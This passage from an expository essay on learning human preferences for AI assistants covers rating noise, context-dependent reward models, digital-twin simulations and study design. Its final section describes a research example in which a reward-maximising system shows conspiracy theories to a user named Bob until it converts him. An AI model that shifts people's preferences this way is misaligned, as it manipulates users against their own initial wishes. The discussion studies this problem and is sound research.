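The categories call for different responses. Ghafouri and colleagues would leave non-attitudes out of training but keep genuine preferences, even when people disagree. Constructed preferences are harder to deal with. Someone could reasonably rate the neutral reply about Kanye West highly for being balanced or poorly for being evasive, so either rating contains some information about what that person cares about.

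The 57 percent in the table covers only ratings the researchers had already found to be inconsistent, which excludes steady preferences, so it doesn't show that 57 percent of all human feedback is meaningless. The researchers also used the content of each exchange to decide whether a preference was plausible. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, largely because they could not think of a reason to prefer one rating to another. The person who rated the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may instead have misunderstood the scale, which the researchers say they can't rule out.

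### Does removing inconsistent raters help?

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters affect the labels that developers would use for training. They measured inconsistency differently for this test, by comparing how much each person's harm ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of requests. People whose ratings varied less within themes than the median person's gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average.

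The researchers then simulated a common practice in which a few people rate each request and the majority decides whether it is harmful. They report that leaving out the more inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6 percent of requests.

However, this measure of inconsistency compares a person's ratings of different items on the same theme, rather than retesting her on the same item. Someone who rates a question about privacy law at 5 and a request to track an ex-partner at 95 would look inconsistent on privacy, although she may be judging both sensibly. Removing people like her makes the labels stricter but not necessarily more accurate.

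Some labels would also flip whenever the group of raters changed, because many requests are close calls. With five raters at a time, 17 requests changed label when the researchers used only the more consistent people, and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent people. Comparing these results with those from randomly chosen raters would show how many of the flips are due to inconsistency. Nobody has yet retrained a reward model on the filtered ratings, so we don't know whether filtering would change a chatbot's behavior.

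Developers probably can't avoid inconsistent ratings by recruiting different people, because age, education, income, politics and several psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in how consistent raters were.

### Could a better noise model solve the problem?

Some researchers would deal with unreliable ratings statistically, by estimating how reliable each person is and how ambiguous each item is, then giving less weight to the doubtful ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge these methods but argue that a single noise model would treat different problems as different amounts of the same noise. A non-attitude contains no information about values, while a constructed preference may contain some if the wording stays fixed. They add that standard noise models handle errors that lean in one direction especially poorly, such as the apparent leniency of inconsistent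 raters.

The evidence for that last point depends on their doubtful measure of inconsistency, but the rest of the reply identifies a real limit. If every rater saw a request in the same wording, no statistical model can separate the effect of the wording from what people think of the request. If different raters saw different wordings, a richer model could estimate that effect and correct for it. So the objection is right about what the methods could do, but most existing datasets lack the information those methods would need.

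### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose 65 out of 100 people prefer response A to response B, but 20 of them give the wrong answer when asked.

| | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers correctly | 65 | 35 |
| 20 wrong answers, spread at random | 59 | 41 |
| 20 wrong answers, all in favour of B | 45 | 55 |

Suppose 65 of 100 people prefer A and 35 prefer B, but 20 of them choose the option they don't prefer. If the errors are random, a fifth of each group switches. Thirteen people move from A to B and seven move from B to A, so most of the errors cancel and A still wins with 59 percent. If the wording of the question favours B, all 20 may move from A to B, which leaves A with 45 percent and reverses the majority. Asking 10,000 people would measure the 59 or 45 percent more precisely, but would not bring either figure closer to 65.

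Random errors in choices therefore make a preference look weaker than it is, but a learner that knows the error rate can correct for them. Here it would calculate (0.59 − 0.20) / (1 − 2 × 0.20) = 0.65. To correct for the wording, it would need to know which way the wording shifts people's choices, and by how much.

Averaging many numerical ratings can cancel almost all of their random error. If individual ratings of a response typically miss the true average by 20 points, the mean of 100 ratings will typically miss it by 2, and the mean of 10,000 by 0.2. But if the wording of the question adds 15 points to everyone's rating, the mean will be about 15 points too high however many people take part.

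PluriHarms contains examples of both kinds of error. In one pair of equivalent requests, about finding weaknesses in software, 22 percent of people rated the two wordings more than 30 points apart. Yet the average ratings were 48 and 49, because the differences ran in both directions and largely cancelled out. In the pair about reactors, a similar share of people, 24 percent, gave ratings that far apart, but the averages were 80 and 65. A developer who averaged the ratings would get nearly the same result for either wording of the software request, but quite different results for the reactor request.

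Collecting more ratings reduces only random error, and it can be expensive. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) estimates that ratings of audio responses need three or four raters per item to be moderately reliable. Good reliability costs about nine times as much as using a single rater.

High reliability also doesn't rule out a shared bias. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare chatbot responses that contained advertisements in different places. Overall preferences in two random halves of the judgments matched closely, with a reliability of about .97, which shows that most of the random error had averaged out. But everyone used the same interface, so any bias it caused would appear in both halves.

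An average over many people may also differ from Ana's own preference, since she could be one of the 35 who prefer B. To reduce random error in its estimate of her preference, an assistant needs more judgments from Ana herself.

### How well could a model predict someone?

Researchers who use language models to simulate specific people often compare a model's accuracy with how consistently people repeat their own answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave 1,052 American adults a two-hour interview, several surveys and some economic games, and repeated the measures two weeks later. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and backgrounds, people gave the same answer 79.5 percent of the time. A language model given each person's interview and other survey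 answers predicted 72.8 percent of the answers correctly.

The model's accuracy was 92 percent of the rate at which people agreed with themselves. But guessing the most common answer to each question was right 59.3 percent of the time, which is already 75 percent of that rate. The model closed about two thirds of the gap between this guessing method and people's own consistency.

The simulations did worse at predicting how people shared money and cooperated in games with real stakes. Adding interviews and surveys did not help. The predictions were about as far off as guessing the average choice, though people's own choices were closer to their first ones when they played again. This fits the earlier finding that how people describe themselves often doesn't predict much about how they behave in a task.

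Retest agreement is also not a true ceiling on a model's accuracy, so a model that matches people's own consistency may still have room to improve. Suppose Ben answers yes to a question 90 percent of the time and no otherwise. Two of his answers will match 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 90 percent of the time. The retest figure is lower because it compares two noisy answers, while the model's prediction need not contain any noise.

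Another group of studies uses Twin-2K-500, a dataset of more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. Researchers use it to build "digital twins," language models supplied with one person's earlier answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the standard twins were 71.7 percent accurate, or about 88 percent of the retest benchmark.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) show in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that accuracy scores for digital twins, which are AI simulations of individual people, mostly reflect knowledge of how people answer on average. They subtracted the average answer to each question, which left only how each person differed from others. In Twin-2K-500, 61 percent of the variation in these differences was stable over about four weeks, and 39 percent was noise. The twins' predictions accounted for only 5 percent of the variation, or about a tenth of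 the stable part. Predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the twins. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a related set of studies, found an average correlation of only .20 between twins' answers and those of the real people.

Despite these failures, much of the variation in people's answers is stable. Ahn and colleagues divided the stable variation into a person effect, such as a general tendency to give high answers, and an interaction between person and question, much as we divided Ana's and Ben's gifts. The person effect accounted for 6 percent of the variation and the interaction for 55 percent, so most of the stable differences between people are specific to particular questions. People's earlier answers to the same questions captured 58 percent of this stable interaction, while the twins captured about 10 percent.

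A retest usually repeats the original wording, so people's answers can be stable and still depend on how researchers word the question. Ben would appear perfectly consistent on such a retest even if a different wording would always reverse his choice.

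## How can a learner separate lasting preferences from the effects of the situation?

When a person's choices change with the situation, a learner can treat the change as noise, as a new preference, or as an old preference applied to new circumstances. The choices often fit all three explanations, so the learner's conclusion depends on what its model treats as constant.

Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant for advice, sometimes at work and sometimes at home. Each time, it offers her a choice between a blunt answer and a gentle one. She picks the blunt answer 80 percent of the time at work and 20 percent of the time at home.

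### One reward plus noise

The simplest models assume that Ana has a single reward function r, which gives each kind of answer the same score everywhere:

P(blunt) = σ(r(blunt) − r(gentle))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Most research on learning from people's comparisons uses a version that compares the total rewards from two series of steps, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025).

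If half of Ana's questions come from work, this model will wrongly represent her as indifferent, as with her gifts to friends and strangers. If three quarters come from work, she picks the blunt answer 65 percent of the time. The model will then score blunt answers slightly higher, and an assistant that always gives the higher-scoring answer will be blunt with her at home too.

### A separate reward for each context

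We can fit Ana's choices perfectly by giving each context k its own reward function:

P(blunt in context k) = σ(rₖ(blunt) − rₖ(gentle))

The difference in reward is then about +1.4 at work and −1.4 at home. But nothing in this model carries over between contexts, so if Ana joins an evening class, the learner has to learn her preferences there from scratch.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, describe the same problem in systems that keep a separate reward for each type of person. These systems predict poorly for someone who fits none of the types until developers collect more data and retrain them. Sun and colleagues propose using a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, to infer a new reward from a few of the person's choices.

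There is a proof that a simplified transformer can't always separate lasting preferences from the effects of the situation using choices alone, even with unlimited examples. In effect, the network estimates the strength of a preference by averaging the choices and multiplying by a fixed number. Suppose each blunt choice counts as +1 and each gentle one as −1. If the true difference in reward is 1, the average is 0.46. If the difference is 4, the average is only 0.96, because it can't exceed 1. With a multiplier that gives the right answer for the weaker preference, the estimate for the stronger one would be about 2.1 instead of 4.

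Sun and colleagues solve this by also recording how long people take to answer, since quick answers tend to indicate strong preferences. But the problem comes from the simplified network more than from the choices, since ordinary logistic regression could recover both differences from enough choices. Response times may still help when there are few examples, although Ana could also answer slowly because she is tired or the text is long.

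### Fixed priorities in changing circumstances

In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) assume that people's priorities stay the same while the context changes how much particular features matter. In their example, a kitchen robot can pass right over a stove that is off but should keep its distance from a hot one, although the owner values safety equally in both cases.

In their experiments, the reward is a weighted sum:

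R(s) = θ₁φ′₁(s) + θ₂φ′₂(s) + …

The state s includes the context, and the weights θ are the person's lasting priorities. Each φ′ is a "calibrated feature", a measurement, such as distance from the stove, that the learner has adjusted for the context.

For Ana, the features might be how clearly an answer tells her what is wrong and how comfortable it makes her feel. Suppose she gives each a weight of 2. At work, mistakes have serious consequences and criticism is routine, so the extra clarity of a blunt answer matters a lot and the loss of comfort matters little. At home, the reverse is true.

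| | Clarity gained from bluntness | Comfort lost from bluntness | Reward for blunt minus gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.4 |
| Home | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.9 = −1.4 |

With these numbers, one set of priorities reproduces all her choices. If a personal crisis later doubled the weight she gives to comfort, the learner would only have to update that weight and could keep what it had learned about work and home.

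But Ana's choices between answers can't separate the weights from the features. Halving the weight on comfort and doubling every comfort score would predict the same choices. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues therefore ask about each feature separately. They show a person two states and ask in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, such as distance from the stove. The person can also answer that the two are equal, which shows when a feature stops mattering. A neural network learns the calibrated feature from these answers. The researchers then ask which of two states the person prefers overall, and use those answers to find the weights.

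In simulations with a robot arm, this method needed about a tenth as many questions about overall preferences as competing methods to reach the same accuracy. With five to ten such questions, it was up to 15 percent more accurate. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features instead of one. The simulated people answered according to the model's assumption that weights stay fixed while features change, so these results don't show that real people's priorities are fixed.

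Forsey-Smerek and colleagues then tested the questions on 12 people, who taught a robot how far to keep a utensil from a person and from a stove. Each participant answered 100 questions per feature and rated four unlabelled models: one that ignored context and three trained on 25, 50 and 100 of their answers. They rated all three trained models above the one that ignored context. Ratings rose between 25 and 50 answers and then levelled off.

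People also differed in how they wanted context to matter. Six of the 12 had similar patterns for the utensil's distance from a person, and the other six had five different patterns. A model built from the most common pattern would have been wrong for half of this small group.

The study shows that people can answer such questions and recognise the results, but it doesn't test whether their weights stay constant between contexts. Someone who is late for work may really care less about safety than usual, and the model would have to represent this incorrectly as a change in how dangerous the stove is. The method also needs features that people can understand. In the simulations, the method sometimes failed to learn that distance from the stove is irrelevant when the stove is off, because randomly chosen questions covered that case poorly.

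### Stating the context

Language models can work with a description of the context in words. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, proposed an early version of this approach. They split the problem into working out the context and predicting what the person prefers in it:

u(x, y) = sum over contexts z of p(z | x) × u((x, z), y)

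Here x is the request, y is an answer, u is how useful the answer is, and p(z | x) is the probability of context z given the request. Suppose Ana types "What do you think of my plan?" without saying where she is. If work and home are equally likely, the difference in expected usefulness between a blunt and a gentle answer is 0.5 × 1.4 − 0.5 × 1.4 = 0. The one-reward model also gave zero, but now the learner can trace the zero to the missing context and ask Ana where she is.

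Pitis and colleagues show that the total error is at most the error in predicting the person's preference in the true context plus the difference between the predictions for the true and guessed contexts. Suppose the learner estimates Ana's difference in reward at +1.2 for work and −1.0 for home. She is at home, where the true value is −1.4, but the learner guesses that she is at work. The error is 2.6, of which 0.4 comes from misjudging what she wants at home and 2.2 from guessing the wrong place.

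A more detailed description of the context makes preferences easier to predict, but the context itself becomes harder to infer. In the extreme case, the description could be "Ana prefers the blunt answer", which already states her preference, so inferring it is as hard as predicting her preference in the first place. The description therefore has to be broad enough to apply to many choices.

To test whether models use context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in pairs. Both examples in a pair have the same request and the same two answers, but their contexts reverse which answer is better. For an essay on pineapple pizza, one context calls for nutritional facts and the other for the effect on the food industry. Without the context, a small reward model picked the better answer 51 percent of the time, which is about chance. With the context, it did so 87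 percent of the time, and training on such pairs raised this to 98.5 percent. On another dataset where context matters, the trained model reached only 79 percent.

Later work suggests that supplying the context is not enough. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) reports that reward models given a full description of a user's values and preferred style picked the right answer at most 75 percent of the time, even though the relevant information was enough to answer every question correctly. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of whether a model uses a person's earlier choices at all. The test reverses those choices, keeps the text of the answers the same, and counts how often the model's prediction reverses too.

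Following the context closely also has risks. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) presents a reward model that adapts to a few example choices in its prompt. When the examples favoured harmful answers, the model came to favour harmful answers too. An assistant that adapts to Ana's context would need some limits that no context can change.

An assistant may also have to work out from old conversations which parts of the context matter. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 756 histories of simulated users, each containing eight earlier conversations and a new request. In one, a researcher wants to emphasize classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen and computational methods when writing with Dr. Park. In a third of the histories, the user has the opposite preference in another context. In another third, the user used to have the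 opposite preference in the same context.

If Ana wants gentle advice at home and blunt advice at work, a learner should keep both preferences, but if she used to want gentle advice at work and no longer does, it should drop the old one. Averaging over all the conversations would mislead the learner in either case.

Kim and colleagues asked ten language models to state the preference relevant to the new request. At most 50 percent of what any model stated matched the user's actual preference, and no model found more than 65 percent of that preference. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better. The results also don't show how often real people's preferences reverse in this way, because a language model invented the users and their preferences.

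### A distribution of preferences

Even in one context, people may want different things on different days. Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger (2026), in *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning*, therefore learn a whole distribution of preferences for each context:

P(choice | X) = ∫ P(choice | c) p(c | X) dc

X describes the context, and c is what the person wants at the moment of choice. The person always picks the best option according to c, so all the variation in their choices comes from c. The rule that links each context to a distribution of c stays the same.

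On this view, Ana may have a definite preference each working day, for blunt advice on 80 percent of days and gentle advice on the rest. The one-reward and separate-reward models assume that her inclination towards bluntness is the same every day and that her answers vary because of noise. Both accounts predict that she picks the blunt answer 80 percent of the time at work. To tell them apart, we could ask her twice on the same day. If her preference is fixed for the day, her two answers will always match. If her inclination is steady and the noise in each answer is independent, they will match only 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

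The difference between situational effects and random noise matters because an assistant can find out what kind of day Ana is having, but can't predict noise. Knowing how much her preferences vary also helps it avoid bad mistakes, for example by choosing an answer that is acceptable on both kinds of day.

Hudson and colleagues tested their method on simulated drivers who choose their own routes, which makes arrival times hard to predict. The method reduced the squared gap between expected and actual results by a factor of 1.6 to 25 compared with other methods that also allow for risk. But the simulated drivers followed the same rule in new contexts as in old ones, which real people may not do. The method also learns from choices pooled across a population. If 80 percent of office workers always want blunt advice and 20 percent never do, the pooled data will look as if everyone were like Ana.

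The approaches differ most in what they predict for a setting the learner hasn't seen, such as Ana's evening class.

| Approach | What stays constant | Prediction for the evening class |
|---|---|---|
| One reward plus noise | The score of each kind of answer | The average of her past choices |
| A separate reward for each context | Nothing that carries over | None |
| Fixed priorities, changing features | Her weights on clarity and comfort | Depends on how much clarity and comfort matter in a class |
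| Stated context | The link between a description and what she wants | Depends on the description, such as "for an exam" or "for fun" |
| Distribution of preferences | The link between context and the range of things she wants | A range, with a probability for each possibility |

### Why variety has to be designed

More data won't help a learner separate the features that might explain a choice if those features always occur together, as with closeness and need in Ana's gifts. If every blunt answer she sees at work is also short, and every gentle one is long, the learner can infer from her choices only that the values she gives to bluntness and brevity add up to 1.4. A few choices between a long blunt answer and a short gentle one would begin to separate the two values.

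The problem is less severe when features overlap only partly, but solving it can still take many observations, as it does when environments are nearly alike. In a standard linear model, measuring the separate effects of two features that correlate at .95 takes about ten times as many observations as it would if they were unrelated.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested what language models conclude when a value and a surface feature always occur together. In the paper's example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who explain the treatment options, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant might learn that the patient wants explanations, or just that the patient wants family doctors.

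In the test, a model read 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. For example, the user might always choose an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The researchers then swapped the two assistants' writing styles, and the model had to predict which assistant the user would choose. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value rather than the style.

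Across nine models, the average score was 0.30, and every model scored below the 0.50 that guessing would give. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 0.33, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25. The number of examples made almost no difference, as we should expect, because 40 examples with the same overlap are no better than five at showing which feature matters.

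The examples fit a user who cares about avoiding harm just as well as one who cares about formal writing, so the data don't determine a correct answer. The score of 0.30 therefore shows which explanation the models favour when the examples fit both, not that they misunderstood the users 70 percent of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable. They also had people check the materials, but told them which value the user preferred, so we don't know how people would do on the models' task.

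The test also provides little evidence about training, because the examples were in the prompt and did not change the models' internal parameters. A reward model trained on thousands of choices might learn something different, especially if developers included cases where values and style would lead to different choices. Pitis and colleagues improved their reward model by training it on contexts that reverse the preference, which suggests that designed data can help, though their model was given the context and didn't have to infer the value. The nine models tested, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also now old, so newer models may tend towards different explanations.

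### Designing a study

To find out which of people's preferences about advice last and which depend on the situation, researchers could ask 200 people to choose between answers in six settings: work, home, a class, a medical problem, a money problem and a quarrel with a friend.

Every participant should answer questions about every setting, in random order. If only office workers answered the questions about work and only parents answered those about home, a difference between the settings could just be a difference between the people. When everyone answers about every setting, researchers can split the variation in choices into the parts due to the person, the situation and the interaction between them, as we did with Ana's and Ben's gifts.

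Researchers should also repeat some questions a week or two later, some in the same words and others reworded. The identical repeats show how often people change their answers for no visible reason. If people give the same answer to 90 percent of the identical repeats but only 75 percent of the reworded ones, the wording accounts for the 15-point difference.

Researchers have to vary features that shouldn't matter, such as length, order and typeface, independently of tone and setting. Four features with two versions each make 16 combinations. Eight well-chosen combinations are enough to estimate each feature's own effect if interactions among three or more features are negligible, but they can't show exactly which pairs of features affect each other. Researchers also have to decide which features shouldn't matter, and participants should be able to correct those decisions. For example, someone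 who reads on a small screen may have a good reason to want short answers.

The hardest test is to train a model on five of the six settings and test it on the sixth, where only something that carries over between settings can help. If researchers instead train it on most of the answers from all six settings and test it on the rest, a model with a separate reward for each setting can score well without finding anything that lasts. They should hold out each setting in turn, because success on one may be luck. Even with thousands of answers, they would have only six such tests, so adding settings may be more useful than adding people. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) includes a related test, in which each simulated user has ten original preferences and three more that a model should be able to infer from them.

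Even carefully designed questions can affect the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed this with a driving game, which they set to deduct one point for each move and award one for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. Participants compared two short stretches of driving. They could prefer the one that earned more points or the one that showed better decisions, and these sometimes differed. Training participants to judge in one of these ways made their answers fit it much better. Changing only the question also had an effect in some cases.

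Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend such methods because answers that fit a learner's model are easier to learn from. This is safe in the game, where the researchers know the true rewards and can check the result, but nobody knows the true rewards for Ana's advice. If we taught her to judge answers only by their clarity, her choices would become more regular, but we could no longer tell from them how much she cares about comfort.

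### When the assistant changes what it measures

An assistant becomes part of Ana's situation because, unlike a study, it stays in her life. If it is always gentle with her at home, she may get used to that and find blunt advice harder to take at work. Her later choices will then partly reflect how the assistant treated her.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of states, actions and rewards to cover this. They add a cognitive state θ, which includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions and determines which reward function R_θ applies. The system's action affects both the next state of the world and the next cognitive state:

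(next s, next θ) ~ T(· | s, θ, a)

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes them at first, so the first one scores −100 points. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores 100. Showing him nothing scores zero. Showing him one in each of n rounds scores −100 + 100(n − 1) in total, which is positive whenever n is greater than two. Over more than two rounds, a system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, judged by his preferences at the time, will therefore convert him, although he didn't want this at the start.

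Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

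Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence is unavoidable and often harmless, so developers should try to govern it instead of trying to eliminate it. Their model adds the person's beliefs b and the design of the interaction m, which covers how the system frames options and asks questions:

(next x, next θ, next b) ~ P(· | x, θ, b, a, m)

Here x is the state of the world and θ now stands for preferences alone. Because the formula includes m, asking Ana what she wants can change what she wants. The system can't observe θ or b directly, so it has to infer them from the same conversations that may be changing them.

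Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how a system may change people. One is that people should endorse what happened when they look back on it. By itself, this limit would permit Bob's conversion, since he is happy with the result afterwards. They also want limits on manipulation and on conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch, and developers would still have to decide how to measure such conflict and how much to allow.

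Developers can measure an assistant's influence on people's preferences by varying the assistant, as they would any other feature of the situation. They could record people's preferences before they start using it, then randomly give some people a blunter assistant and others a gentler one. Suppose both groups initially choose gentle advice at home 80 percent of the time. If after three months the figure is 90 percent with the gentler assistant and 70 percent with the blunter one, the choice of assistant has created a 20-point difference. A third group with no assistant would show how much preferences change anyway. These comparisons can't show which group's preferences an assistant ought to follow.
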